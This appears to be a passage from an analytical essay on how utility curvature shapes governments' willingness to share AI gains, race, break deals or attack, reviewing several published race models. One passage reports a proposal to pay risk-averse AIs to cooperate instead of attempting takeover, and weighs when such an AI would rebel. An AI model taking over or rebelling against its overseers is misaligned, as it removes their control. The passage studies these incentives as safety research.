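c^(1−γ) = p × M^(1−γ) + (1−p) × L^(1−γ)

Dividing both sides by M^(1−γ) turns the certainty equivalent into a share of the prize:

(c/M)^(1−γ) = p + (1−p) × (L/M)^(1−γ)

If gamma is below 1, the exponent 1−γ is positive, so the last term approaches zero as the prize grows and L/M shrinks. This leaves c/M = p^(1/(1−γ)). At even odds, this share is one half for linear utility, one quarter for the square root and one sixteenth for a gamma of 0.75. A larger prize can't reduce the required share below that limit.

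With logarithmic utility, the required share is (L/M)^(1−p), which falls towards zero as the prize grows, even though logarithmic utility has no ceiling. When gamma is above 1, the required amount itself levels off as the prize grows, approaching a fixed multiple of the loser's payoff, L × (1−p)^(−1/(γ−1)). This limit is 2L when gamma is 2 and the odds are even.

Concave utility is therefore not enough for abundance to drive the required share towards zero; gamma must be 1 or more. A government with square-root utility and an 80% chance of winning wants about 64% of the prize, whether the prize is ten thousand units or ten trillion. Its rival may be willing to share, but the two will not agree on an even split, and larger forecasts of AI's benefits won't change that.

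### Values of gamma close to 1

Levy (2024), in *Relative risk aversion must be close to 1*, argues that only values of gamma between 0.75 and 1.15 avoid choices that hardly anyone would make. For the lower bound, he considers a gamble with a 1% chance of owning all the world's wealth, which he puts at roughly $1,000 trillion, and a 99% chance of having $1. By the formula above, someone with square-root utility would value this gamble at one ten-thousandth of the prize, or $100 billion. At a gamma of 0.75, the gamble is worth about $10 million. Levy thinks nearly everyone would rather have a guaranteed $10 million, so he concludes that gamma must be higher than 0.75. For the upper bound, he points out that anyone with a gamma above 1.15 would choose a guaranteed $1 over an even chance of having one cent or all the world's wealth.

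Levy's bounds rest on introspection, since nobody can run these experiments, and they concern a person's own wealth. Logarithmic utility doesn't do very well by his standard either, because someone who had it would sell the 1% chance of owning the world for $1.41. The lower bound also depends on how much wealth exists. If the world were a thousand times richer, the same comparison with $10 million would rule out every gamma below about 0.82.

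Even if Levy's range is right, it includes governments that would behave very differently. With a prize of a million units and even odds, a government at either end of the range would gladly accept half. With a 90% chance of winning, a government whose gamma is 0.75 would need about 67% of the prize to agree to a split, one with logarithmic utility would need 25%, and one whose gamma is 1.15 would need only 3%. Predicting whether the leading side in a race would agree to an even split would therefore require a very precise estimate of gamma.

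Increasing the size of the prize has the least effect on the government most likely to win, whose consent is also the hardest to get. A government with logarithmic utility will accept half once the prize exceeds roughly 2^(1/(1−p)) units, where p is its chance of winning. That threshold is about a thousand units at 90%, a million at 95% and 10^30 at 99%. Almost no plausible prize would persuade a government that was 99% sure of winning to share equally, though it would still accept a deal that gave it the larger share. Drexler argues that nobody could justify such confidence, because secret projects, unpredictable advances in algorithms and the unknown outcome of a conflict between AI systems will keep the winner uncertain until it is too late to change course.

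### When the curve changes with scale

The standard family assigns an actor the same gamma at every level of wealth, but a real government may have several goals, and extra resources may lose value faster for some than for others. Suppose a government has logarithmic utility for most purposes and a small linear concern, perhaps an ideological project that can always use more resources. Let its utility be log₁₀(r) + r/10,000. At its present 10 units, the linear part contributes about a thousandth of its utility, and observers of its behaviour would probably not notice it.

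At even odds, this government needs about 10% of a prize of 100 units and 3% of a prize of 10,000, so a larger prize at first makes it more willing to share. But it becomes less willing when the prize reaches a million units, where it needs 47%, because at that size the linear concern accounts for nearly all the difference between winning and losing.

The reverse can happen if utility is r/(r + 1,000), which is nearly linear for small amounts and approaches a ceiling for large ones. This government needs 48% of a prize of 100 units, 8% of 10,000 and 0.1% of a million. Both governments would look much like other governments in today's decisions, or in any experiment with modest stakes. Their choices about a very large prize would depend on which of their goals more resources could still advance after the others are satisfied.

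### Rank, power and defence

Drexler lists several other influences on how far rivals' goals would conflict, including two that favour sharing. Some desires can be fully satisfied, which would make utility level off faster than the logarithm. Any number of people can use the same information at once, so they have less to fight over as information makes up more of the economy.

Drexler's argument has more trouble with governments that care about rank. A government that cared only about its percentage of the world's resources would gain nothing from growth, and it should bid for 90% whenever the risk of ending up with almost nothing was below 44%, however large the total. Drexler replies that growth can make everyone richer without changing their ranking. In his talk's example, billionaires stay at the top and build starships, while the global poor stay at the bottom but have orbital spacecraft.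 This might satisfy people who want to keep their current position, but it doesn't help when two powers both want to be first.

Drexler connects the desire for power over others with fear. He says people object to someone else having great wealth and security because the owners tend to use them at other people's expense. In the thousandfold case, a state with 2,000 units would be 200 times as rich as it is today but could still be at the mercy of a rival with 18,000, because growth doesn't change the ratio between them.

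Drexler puts his hope in better defences. States often face a security dilemma, in which weapons that one side builds to protect itself look threatening to the other, which then arms too. Systems that could only defend would offer a way out, though Drexler doesn't make the case for them in his 2024 essay. He later wrote that abundance addresses the motive for conflict but not the problem of security. He thinks states would also need to be confident that their defences would hold and able to verify that nobody was preparing to strike. AI could help by letting them build such defences quickly and together.

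The small shares in the table depend on the hope that a government could keep what it was given. A government with logarithmic utility would take 1% of 10,000 units instead of racing at even odds, but only if a neighbour with the other 9,900 would not seize its 100.

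## When the share is not secure and losing means subjugation

A government that agrees to share has to hold back in the race, and may end up with the loser's payoff if its rival then breaks the agreement. Forethought accepts that a deal between great powers might fail, but argues that both could still sign it if the terms were attractive enough. How much risk they could accept depends on their utility curves and on what happens to the side that complied if the other breaks the agreement.

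### How much risk of failure a government can accept

Let the utility of winning be 1 and the utility of losing be 0, which is allowed because the scale for utility is arbitrary. The utility of a guaranteed share, s, then lies between them. For 5,000 units in the running example:

s = (u(5,000) − u(1)) / (u(10,000) − u(1))

This gives an s of 0.50 for linear utility, 0.70 for the square root, 0.92 for the logarithm and 0.9999 for a gamma of 2. A government with probability p of winning gets an expected utility of p from racing. If the promised share fails with probability q and leaves the government with the loser's payoff, restraint has an expected utility of (1 − q) × s. Restraint is at least as good as racing when:

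q ≤ 1 − p/s

The highest risk of failure that each government could accept for a 5,000-unit share is therefore:

| Chance of winning the race | Linear | Square root | Logarithmic | Gamma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 86% | 89% | 90% |
| 50% | 0% | 29% | 46% | Just under 50% |
| 90% | Always races | Always races | 3% | 10% |

However concave its utility curve, a government won't sign an agreement that carries a risk of defeat above 1 − p, its chance of losing the race. A leader with a 90% chance of winning would want an agreement that is at least 90% reliable, even if it were offered nearly everything.

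A larger share can make up for weak enforcement, but mainly if utility is linear. At even odds, raising the offer from 5,000 units to 9,000 increases the maximum risk that a government with linear utility could accept from zero to 44%. For a government with logarithmic utility, the same raise increases the maximum only from 46% to 49%, so better enforcement would be worth more to it than a better offer.

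The formula assumes that a broken agreement is as bad as defeat, but a betrayal might only restart the race, with the government that kept its word somewhat behind. If that government's chance of winning is then p′, it can accept a risk of betrayal of up to (s − p)/(s − p′). A government with logarithmic utility that has a 50% chance of winning today, and would have a 25% chance after a betrayal, can accept a 63% risk. If its chance would still be 50% after a betrayal, it should sign however likely the agreement is to fail.

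### Why fear of subjugation can favor restraint

Suppose a government values every unit equally but considers subjugation as bad as owing 100,000 units. On a scale from 0 for losing to 1 for winning, a 5,000-unit share then has a utility of 0.95. With even odds of winning a race, the government could accept a 48% risk that sharing fails. It behaves almost exactly like a government with logarithmic utility, because sharing is much closer in utility to winning than to losing.

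In this model, fear of subjugation can never turn a government that would share into one that would race, though it is a common argument for racing. The fear pushes s towards 1, and a higher s always makes restraint more attractive. As s approaches 1, the government picks whichever option makes losing less likely. Fear favors racing only when losing is more likely under the agreement than in the race, and in that case every other government with the same odds would race too.

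In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman give an example, assuming that states care above all about survival. The United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that, if it holds back, China will develop superintelligence and then either dominate the United States or lose control of the technology. If the United States considers these outcomes equally bad, it will go ahead, despite the danger to humanity. With an agreement that reduced the risk from China to below 10%, it could choose to hold back.

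The United States might also hold back if it considered extinction worse than subjugation. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton, who thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity with the first atomic test. Suppose China would also have a 10% chance of losing control, so that American restraint carries a 2% risk of extinction and an 18% risk of subjugation. Suppose too that the United States values its present independence almost as much as winning. It should then hold back if the drop in utility from subjugation to extinction is more than 1.25 times the drop from winning to subjugation.

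Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* applies the same condition to AI systems. It proposes training them so that the utility of w dollars is u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw), which never exceeds 1, and then paying them to cooperate. In the $394 example given earlier, α is 0.01. A 51% chance of payment gives the AI an expected utility of 0.51 × (1 − e^(−3.94)), just above the 0.5 from trying to take over the world. If the AI's estimated probability of payment were no higher than that of a successful takeover, no amount would be enough.

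Forethought also considers whether such an AI might rebel to prevent a catastrophe. In its example, the catastrophe has a 20% chance of happening, and a rebellion has a 50% chance of preventing it entirely, so rebelling cuts the risk to 10%. If the AI cooperates, the risk stays at 20%, but the AI has a 51% chance of receiving a payment it can use to make the catastrophe less severe. Cooperating therefore leaves a 9.8% chance of an unmitigated catastrophe, slightly less than the 10% from rebelling, so the AI cooperates.

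For a government, the equivalent would be something it could keep even if the agreement failed. Suppose a rival's betrayal left it with its present 10 units instead of 1. At even odds, a logarithmic government could then accept a 63% risk of betrayal, and a government with a gamma of 2 could accept any risk. Negotiators might help such governments more by protecting what they already have than by promising them a larger share of future resources.

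### Whether either side would break the deal

A government that has signed a deal may later see a chance to break out, abandoning the deal to try to win everything. If the deal is otherwise secure and a failed attempt would leave the government with the loser's payoff, it should stay in as long as its chance of success is below s. With 5,000 units, a government with linear utility would break out if its chance were above 50%. One with logarithmic utility would wait until its chance was above 92%, and one with a gamma of 2 would wait until it was nearly certain of success.

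Deals are less stable when they give a side a smaller share. In the earlier example of a linear United States and a logarithmic China, Nash's bargaining rule gave China 1,379 units. With that share, China would break out of the deal if its chance of winning rose above 78%. A logarithmic government with a 10% chance of winning would accept as little as 2.5 units to stay out of the race, but it would rejoin the race if its chance rose at all. The stronger side therefore has a reason to offer more than the minimum.

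Suspicion also makes a deal less stable, because staying in is worth less to a government that expects betrayal. A government with logarithmic utility and 5,000 units that sees a 30% risk of its rival breaking out should break out first if its own chance of success is above 65%, and its rival can make the same calculation.

Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) develops Fearon's point that states may be unable to commit to a bargain they both prefer to war, and extends it to risk-seeking states and to disputes over something indivisible. Powell traces three kinds of conflict to large, rapid shifts in power: wars to stop a rival from growing stronger, attacks to gain the advantage of striking first, and disputes over things that affect future bargaining power, such as strategic territory. In Leventoğlu and Slantchev's (2007) summary of his argument, a state in the second kind of conflict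 must either strike first or let its opponent have that advantage.

In *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell works out when a shift in power is too large for any agreement to survive. Two sides divide a flow of benefits and can commit to how they divide today's but not tomorrow's. The declining side would do better by fighting now than later. The rising side can give it everything available today, but can't credibly promise it more tomorrow than the declining side could still win by fighting then. Bargaining fails when the shift in power is larger than the surplus from avoiding a fight.

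The same problem could arise in an AI race. Suppose China has an even chance of winning today but will have only a 10% chance next year. The two powers have 20 units between them at present. The United States could let China have all 20, and even let it keep them on top of whatever the race brings next year. China would compare these certainty equivalents:

| China's utility curve | Racing now | Taking the 20 units and waiting |
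|---|---|---|
| Linear | 5,000.5 units | 1,021 units |
| Logarithmic | 100 units | 39 units |
| Gamma 2 | 2 units | 23 units |

China would race now if its utility were linear or logarithmic, although both powers might prefer a reliable agreement. Two powers with logarithmic utility could gain a surplus of 9,800 units from sharing, but almost all of it is future wealth that a dominant United States could refuse to hand over. Only a China with a gamma of 2 could safely take the 20 units and wait. Powell notes that borrowing or foreign aid could ease the problem by increasing what the stronger side can pay today.

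### Keeping the weaker side able to race

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager 2022), a preliminary paper, proposes that the leader share technology with the laggard instead of paying it money. In the paper's model, two states build up AI knowledge through costly research until one reaches transformative AI. Neither knows in advance how far away that breakthrough is. The winner gains utility in every later period, and the loser loses utility. New technology also sometimes causes accidents that harm both sides.

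Suppose the leader makes regular payments to the laggard for staying out of the race. As the leader's advantage grows, it has less reason to pay, and once the laggard is too far behind to compete, the leader can stop paying. The laggard foresees this and would rejoin the race shortly before that point. The leader foresees that too, so it would stop paying even earlier. The same reasoning applies at each earlier point, so the agreement can fail from the start. A single large payment also fails, because the laggard could take the money and continue racing.

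Under a technology-sharing agreement, the leader gives the laggard an older discovery whenever it makes a new one. This keeps the gap between them constant and preserves the laggard's ability to resume the race, so the laggard's chance of winning after a betrayal, p′, doesn't shrink while it cooperates. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard resumes research, the agreement ends permanently.

This advantage matters most when discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is still far away. If discoveries are rare, the laggard can expect many payments before the payments end, so money may work too. Stafford and Trager also find cases in which only money works.

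The size of the lead can decide whether technology sharing is possible. In one example, where a defeated state loses 4 in each period, both states cooperate if the leader is two discoveries ahead. If the lead is only one discovery, the laggard would rather race, and if it is three or more, the leader would rather race. If a defeated state loses only 1 in each period, the leader has less to fear from a race and won't share, whatever the size of its lead. So a worse defeat can make an agreement possible, as fear of subjugation did in the simpler model.

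Stafford and Trager find that some agreements would survive even if the leader couldn't detect secret research. The laggard would have to fund that research and risk an accident that exposed it. If transformative AI is far off, or accidents are likely or damaging, cheating may not be worthwhile. Some agreements also survive when the laggard can't see what the leader has discovered, as long as the leader hands something over on a fixed schedule.

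Under the bargain, the leader still reaches transformative AI first, and the laggard then suffers the consequences of losing. The laggard gets useful technology and fewer accidents in the meantime, but no protection from what the winner does afterwards. A government that dreaded subjugation would accept this only if it thought it would almost certainly lose anyway. The players in the model are also indifferent to risk, so the bargain depends on avoiding wasteful research and accidents.

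Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. The original draft by the United States and the Soviet Union focused on stopping the spread of weapons. Other states, some of them nearly able to build a bomb, objected that they would get nothing in return, and the final text of 1968 promised them access to civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them.

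Stafford and Trager acknowledge that alliances also help explain this restraint, and that one critic, Swango, denies that the treaty was a trade of technology for restraint. Some studies have found that states which receive civilian assistance are more likely to pursue weapons. Sharing knowledge preserves the laggard's ability to race, which protects it from betrayal but also makes it better able to cheat.

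Forethought suggests other ways to keep both sides able to respond. They could grow in step, so that neither could gain a decisive advantage with a single violation. They might deliberately remain vulnerable to each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they limited missile defences. Each could install AI systems that would punish violations even when its leaders no longer wanted to, or the two could build a joint force to enforce the agreement. But the technology for a breakout might be easy to develop in secret, and each side would have to verify that the other's AI systems worked as claimed.

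### Prisoner's dilemma or trust game

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer mutual restraint to a race. Katzke and Futerman argue that it is closer to a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt. In that game, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race.

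The game two governments face depends on whether a government gains by racing alone. If its chance of winning against a restrained rival is above s, it should race, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the chance is below s, it should hold back as long as it trusts its rival to do the same, and the game is a trust dilemma. The same condition determines whether a government should break out of a deal.

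*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an online essay, works out the condition for a race that might end in disaster. Let W be how much better winning is than a mutual pause, and D how much worse disaster is. If the winner might lose control of its AI, the game is a trust dilemma when the chance of this is above:

W / (W + D)

For example, if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. The threshold doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose to the rival, because a government that races alone can't lose to a rival that has paused. The essay is partly a reply to the commentator Hunter Ash, who argued that mutual restraint would work only if the chance of disaster were well above 50%. He would be right only if, compared with a pause, the gain from winning were larger than the loss from disaster.

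The curve and the benefits of restraint both move this threshold. Suppose that a government racing alone wins 10,000 units unless there is a disaster, which leaves it with 1. The game becomes a trust dilemma when the risk of disaster is above the following levels:

| What each side gets from mutual restraint | Linear | Logarithmic | Gamma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 units | 50% | 7.5% | 0.01% |
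| Its present 10 units | 99.9% | 75% | 10% |

Two governments that have logarithmic utility and see a 15% risk of disaster are therefore in a trust dilemma if they can share the gains from AI, but not if they can only stop. If governments consider disaster far worse than being left with 1 unit, the thresholds are lower for every utility curve.

Katzke and Futerman reach their conclusion by combining the risk of losing control with the risk of war and the risk that whoever controls superintelligence will seize power at home. They illustrate it with a game in which mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side and mutual racing is worth 1. If only one side races, their definition of the game implies that it should get 2 and the other side 0, though their table appears to swap these two payoffs. Each side should then hold back if it thinks the chance of the other doing so is above one in nine. If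 mutual restraint were worth only 3, that threshold would rise to one in two. Verification can therefore be far from perfect if mutual restraint is valuable enough.

Inspectors may also learn things that a state needs to keep secret. Katzke and Futerman cite Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because monitoring tends to reveal either too little to establish trust or so much that it endangers the state being monitored. Katzke and Futerman expect this to be less of a problem for superintelligence than for AI in general, because a superintelligence project would need huge data centres that look different from ordinary civilian ones. They admit this could change if developers learn to train such systems across many sites or with much less computing power.

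Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom the essay quotes, doubts that an agreement would survive. He argues that a lead of a few months could be permanent, so the temptation to break out would be too great. This is most convincing if governments have linear utility, since they would abandon an even split for anything above a 50% chance of winning. Governments with logarithmic utility would break out only if they thought they were over 92% likely to succeed, so a one-in-ten risk of losing control would be enough to stop them. They could still race if each expected the other to.

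### Standing still and attacking first

A moratorium would leave both powers with about their present 10 units. A linear government would prefer racing to a moratorium if its chance of winning were above 0.09%. For a logarithmic government the threshold is 25%, and for one with a gamma of 2 it is 90%. At even odds, two logarithmic governments would rather race than pause, even though each would accept a guaranteed 100 units instead of racing. The essay on the prisoner's dilemma calls this a deadlock, because both sides prefer mutual racing to a mutual pause. A moratorium would appeal to them more if it allowed other kinds of AI to make both countries richer, as Katzke and Futerman's proposed treaty would.

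A government that is losing the race may also attack the leader's data centres or chip factories. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes the general problem. Both states would like the rising state to promise not to exploit its future power, but they know that nothing will enforce the promise once it is dominant. The declining state may therefore go to war while it still can.

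Suppose a laggard has a 10% chance of winning. Racing is worth about 1,001 units to it if it has linear utility, 2.5 if it has logarithmic utility and 1.1 if its gamma is 2. Suppose also that a successful attack would end the race and leave the laggard with its present 10 units, while a failed one would leave it with 1. A laggard with linear utility would never attack, because even certain success would leave it with 10 units instead of a gamble worth about 1,001. A laggard with logarithmic utility should attack if the attack's chance of success is above 40%, and one with a gamma of 2 should attack if that chance is above 11%.

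Concave utility therefore makes a laggard willing to stay peaceful for a small share, but also readier to attack. The leader can usually prevent the attack by offering a little more. If the logarithmic laggard has a 60% chance of stopping the race by force, it will want about 4 units to stay peaceful instead of 2.5, which is still a tiny part of 10,000. But if the laggard doubts that it will receive and keep those units, attacking may still be its best option.

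In this example, a government with logarithmic utility has no reason to attack if its chance of winning is above 25%, since racing is worth more to it than its present 10 units. Katzke and Futerman make a similar point in their list of conditions under which the United States could race without a serious risk of war. China might not realise how important superintelligence is, but then the United States would have little reason to race. The United States might hide its progress, but such a large project would be hard to conceal. Or China might expect to win, which would require a close race with little time for safety. Better protection against espionage could increase the risk of attack, because a rival that can't keep up by stealing the leader's work has more reason to destroy it.

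The calculation changes if a failed attack is much worse than losing the race. Suppose nuclear retaliation would leave the attacker with a hundredth of a unit. A laggard with logarithmic utility would then want an 80% chance of success before attacking, and one with a gamma of 2 would want 99%. The second government, which was readier to attack when failure meant only defeat, is now more cautious. Katzke and Futerman think a rival might still take the risk if it believed that a limited attack, perhaps with cyber or conventional weapons, would not lead to all-out war.

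Powell identifies another motive for war, which doesn't require the balance of power to shift. A state may attack because it expects deterring a rival indefinitely to cost more than eliminating the threat. An AI agreement that required each side to maintain expensive defences and inspections forever could create the same temptation, even if neither side was pulling ahead.

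## What published models of AI races assume about payoffs

Most formal models of AI races do not specify a utility curve. They assign a number to each of a few outcomes, usually winning, losing and disaster. Utility has no natural zero or unit, so two of the three numbers can be set arbitrarily. The third, usually the loser's payoff, shows how losing compares with winning and with disaster. It depends on what the loser keeps and how quickly the value of extra resources declines, so a modeller who chooses it also makes an assumption about the curve.

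### Enmity between the racers

Many later models build on the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI succeeds instead of causing a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

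The enmity parameter, e, is the utility a team loses if a rival wins instead, divided by the utility it loses if its own victory turns into a disaster. It could be high because the team hates its rival, because losers keep very little, or because the team has linear utility and wants everything the winner would take.

The effect of e on safety is easiest to see when every team knows the others' capabilities. Suppose the leader's capability exceeds the second team's by ∆ and the leader has chosen a safety level of s. To overtake the leader, the second team must cut its own safety to just below s − ∆. Its expected utility from winning would then also be just below s − ∆, while its expected utility from staying behind is (1 − e) × s. The second team has no reason to overtake if s is at most ∆/e, so the leader sets s to ∆/e, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.2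 if e is 1, 0.4 if e is 0.5, and 1 if e is 0.2 or less.

For two teams and a µ of 1, the average risk of disaster in this case is e − e²/3, or 67% when e is 1 and 42% when e is 0.5. The same reduction in e lowers the risk from 50% to zero if no team knows any capability, even its own, and from 67% to 56% if each team knows only its own. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity (e) by building trust, sharing technologies, merging projects or agreeing on common aims. Sharing the winner's gains would also lower e, by an amount that depends on the utility curve.

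The model excludes values of e above 1, so it can't represent teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's victory, such as officials who would rather die than live under communism.

### The winner's advantage and the cost of losing control

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, models two states choosing between racing to superintelligence and pausing. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, as described earlier. If the winner loses control of its AI, both states get −C. C can be larger than 1, so a catastrophe can be much worse than total defeat. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while one that pauses has none. The 15% figure draws on surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes this bad.

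Pausing also slows a state down. How much it slows the state depends on σ, which measures uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible and what it takes to build it. When σ is 0.1, two equally capable states each have a 50% chance of winning if both race or both pause, but a state that races while its rival pauses has an 82% chance.

Suppose W and C are both 1. If both states pause, each has an even chance of winning safely, which is worth 0.50. A state that races alone gets 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15), or about 0.57, so it will race. If W is 0.7 instead, the loser gets 0.3. A mutual pause is then worth 0.65 and racing alone is worth 0.63, so a state will pause if it expects its rival to pause.

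The paper's appendix gives the general conditions. Let q be the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. With σ at 0.1, a state pauses in response to a pause if:

C ≥ 5.18 × W × q − 1

It pauses even if its rival races if:

C ≥ 19.7 × W × q − 1

These thresholds separate four "strategic worlds". For two equally capable states, three of them are possible:

| Strategic world | What the states do | Cost C when W is 1 | Cost C when W is 0.7 |
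|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.6 | Below 0.8 |
| Trust | Each pauses only if it expects the other to | 1.6 to 8.9 | 0.8 to 5.9 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9 | Above 5.9 |

In the fourth world, Subversion, the leading state pauses and the laggard races. If the leader has a 90% chance of winning and W is 1, this happens when C is between about 1.0 and 3.7. By racing alone, the laggard raises its chance of winning from 10% to 33%. The leader would rather accept that than add its own risk of a catastrophe. Lowering W to 0.7 lowers the range to 0.4 to 2.3, because the laggard has less to gain from overtaking.

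Greater uncertainty about the technology also favors a pause, because cutting safety then gives a state less of an advantage. With W at 1 and σ at 0.2 instead of 0.1, two equally capable states leave Preemption when C exceeds 0.8 and reach Safe Harmony when C exceeds 2.2.

### Translating a curve into W and e

The paper describes W as a feature of the situation that reflects how hostile the states are, how much the loser benefits from the winner's technology, and how quickly winning leads to military superiority. Two analysts could agree on all three factors and still choose different values of W if they disagree about how much the winner values what it gets beyond the loser's portion.

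If total defeat leaves a state with 1 unit, as in the running example, the translation is:

W = (u(winner's units) − u(loser's units)) / (u(winner's units) − u(1))

Suppose the winner of the 10,000 units must hand a tenth of them to the loser, so that one side gets 9,000 and the other 1,000. With linear utility, W is 8,000/8,999, or about 0.89. With logarithmic utility in base 10, it is 0.954/3.954, or about 0.24. If a disaster would also leave each side with 1 unit, Armstrong's e has the same value. The table shows what this does in both models, for two equally matched states in one and for two teams that know each other's capabilities in the other:

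| Utility curve | W or e | Disaster risk in Armstrong's model | C needed to pause if the rival pauses | C needed to pause if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.89 | 63% | 1.3 | 7.8 |
| Square root | 0.67 | 52% | 0.7 | 5.6 |
| Logarithmic | 0.24 | 22% | Any | 1.4 |
| Gamma 2 | 0.0009 | Under 0.1% | Any | Any |

Without a transfer to the loser, the disaster risk in Armstrong's model would be 67% for every utility curve. Promising the loser a tenth of the prize barely reduces that risk for actors with linear utility, but cuts it by two-thirds for those with logarithmic utility. The same promise also takes two equally matched states with logarithmic utility out of Preemption. Each would pause if it trusted the other to do the same, even if a catastrophe were no worse than total defeat.

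When the loser keeps only 1 unit, W is 1 under every utility curve. A winner-take-all model therefore gives the same results whether states have linear or logarithmic utility, unless it also includes an outcome between victory and total defeat, such as an agreed share.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* doesn't include an agreement to share resources. Its states compete as safely as they can during a mutual pause, and one of them still wins. With W at 1, two equally matched states therefore value a mutual pause at 0.50, whatever their utility curves. If they also agreed to divide the 10,000 units equally, states with linear utility would still value the pause at 0.50, but states with logarithmic utility would value it at 0.92. Racing alone is worth at most 0.69, even if C is zero. States with linear utility would still hold back only if C were at least about 1.6, while states with logarithmic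 utility would hold back at any C if each trusted the other. A moratorium combined with a sharing agreement could therefore succeed where a moratorium alone would fail, but only between states with concave utility.

The utility curve also affects C if a catastrophe is a loss of resources. Suppose a catastrophe leaves each state with a hundredth of a unit and the winner would otherwise have 9,000. C is then about 0.0001 with linear utility, 0.5 with logarithmic utility and 99 with a gamma of 2. A state with linear utility that saw a catastrophe as a loss of resources would never come close to pausing. If the catastrophe is extinction, a government may care about its people's survival for reasons other than resources, and the modeller then has to choose C directly.

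The same is true of defeat. A government that dreads subjugation could have a W close to 1 even if its utility is strongly concave in resources and the winner promises it 1,000 units.

### Payoffs in other race models

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add a pledge to Armstrong's model. Before the race, every firm promises to donate a share τ of the prize to good causes if it wins. A second enmity, e_wc, measures how far firms value those donations less than winning the same money. The pledge multiplies the enmity between firms by:

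(1 − τ) / (1 − τ × e_wc)

If the original enmity is 1, firms pledge half the prize, and e_wc is 0.4, the effective enmity falls to 0.625. For two firms that know each other's capabilities, with µ = 1, the risk of disaster falls from 67% to 49%. Each firm's expected payoff before it learns its capability rises from 0.17 to 0.28, even though the winner gives away half its prize.

This formula is linear in the prize, so a winner that gives away half loses half of the value it gets from its own wealth. With logarithmic utility and a prize of 10,000 units, it would lose only 7.5%. A firm with logarithmic utility would therefore sacrifice less by signing, but the pledge would also do less to reduce the intensity of the race, because winning would remain almost as attractive. If firms valued the donations as much as before, the effective enmity would be about 0.76 and the risk 57%. Concave utility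 therefore weakens the case for giving the money to outside causes and strengthens the case for giving some of it to the loser.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, let two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. The first to reach AGI gets A, the other gets B, and both pay a cost c if either accelerates. If only one accelerates, the slower country has a chance x of being first, which is below one half. The countries face a prisoner's dilemma when:

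(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

Otherwise, both can stably hold back if they trust each other, as in the trust dilemma described earlier. A is defined as the expected present value of the benefits, which appears to be a sum of money. If so, the model assumes linear utility.

Suppose that the winner of a race between two countries gets 9,000 units of resources and the loser gets 1,000. Each country has an even chance of winning unless only one accelerates, in which case the other's chance falls to 20%. Acceleration might also cause a disaster that leaves both countries with 1 unit. With linear utility, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if the risk of disaster is below 32%. With logarithmic utility, the threshold is 7.6%. Two analysts who agreed that the risk was 15% could therefore disagree about whether the countries faced a prisoner's dilemma or only needed to trust each other, solely because they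 assumed different utility functions.

In a repeated version of the model, the countries also earn returns from ordinary AI progress until one of them reaches AGI. Mutual restraint is easier to sustain if these returns are higher at the baseline pace and if AGI is unlikely in any one round. The returns matter more if utility is concave. For a country with 10 units, earning another 10 is worth about 0.1% of the 8,000-unit gap between first and second place under linear utility, but almost a third of the gap under logarithmic utility.

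Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss the curve more openly than the other race models do. They study AI chips with a built-in processor that lets owners prove how they have used them, and ask whether states would cheat on a treaty that relied on such chips. They set the utility of cooperation at 1 and the utilities of defeat and catastrophe both at 0. A state will comply if:

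(value of winning) × (1 − risk of catastrophe) × (chance of winning after cheating) < 1

They reason that winning would be worth between 2 and 10 if states valued resources linearly, depending on the share each state expected to hold under the treaty, and close to 1 if states were nearly indifferent to further gains. They choose 1.5 as a compromise. With that value and a 10% risk of catastrophe, the treaty holds if a state that cheats would have less than a 74% chance of winning.

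For a state that expects half of the 10,000 units under the treaty, a value of 1.5 for winning implies a gamma of about 0.4, which is slightly less curved than the square root. With logarithmic utility, winning is worth 1.08 times as much as complying to a state that expects half, and 1.33 times as much to one that expects a tenth. The first state would comply even if cheating guaranteed victory, and the second would comply unless its chance of winning was above 83%. With linear utility, the limits are 56% for the first state and 11% for the second. The curvature of utility affects these limits more than the uncertainty about catastrophe does, since lowering that risk from 10% to 5% only reduces the paper's limit from 74% to 70%.

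Aarne and Petrie admit that treating defeat as equal to catastrophe is unrealistic, because states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. If defeat were worth 0.5, the treaty would hold only if a cheater's chance of winning were below 61%. Cheating is safer when defeat is more tolerable, as it was for the insecure agreements discussed earlier.

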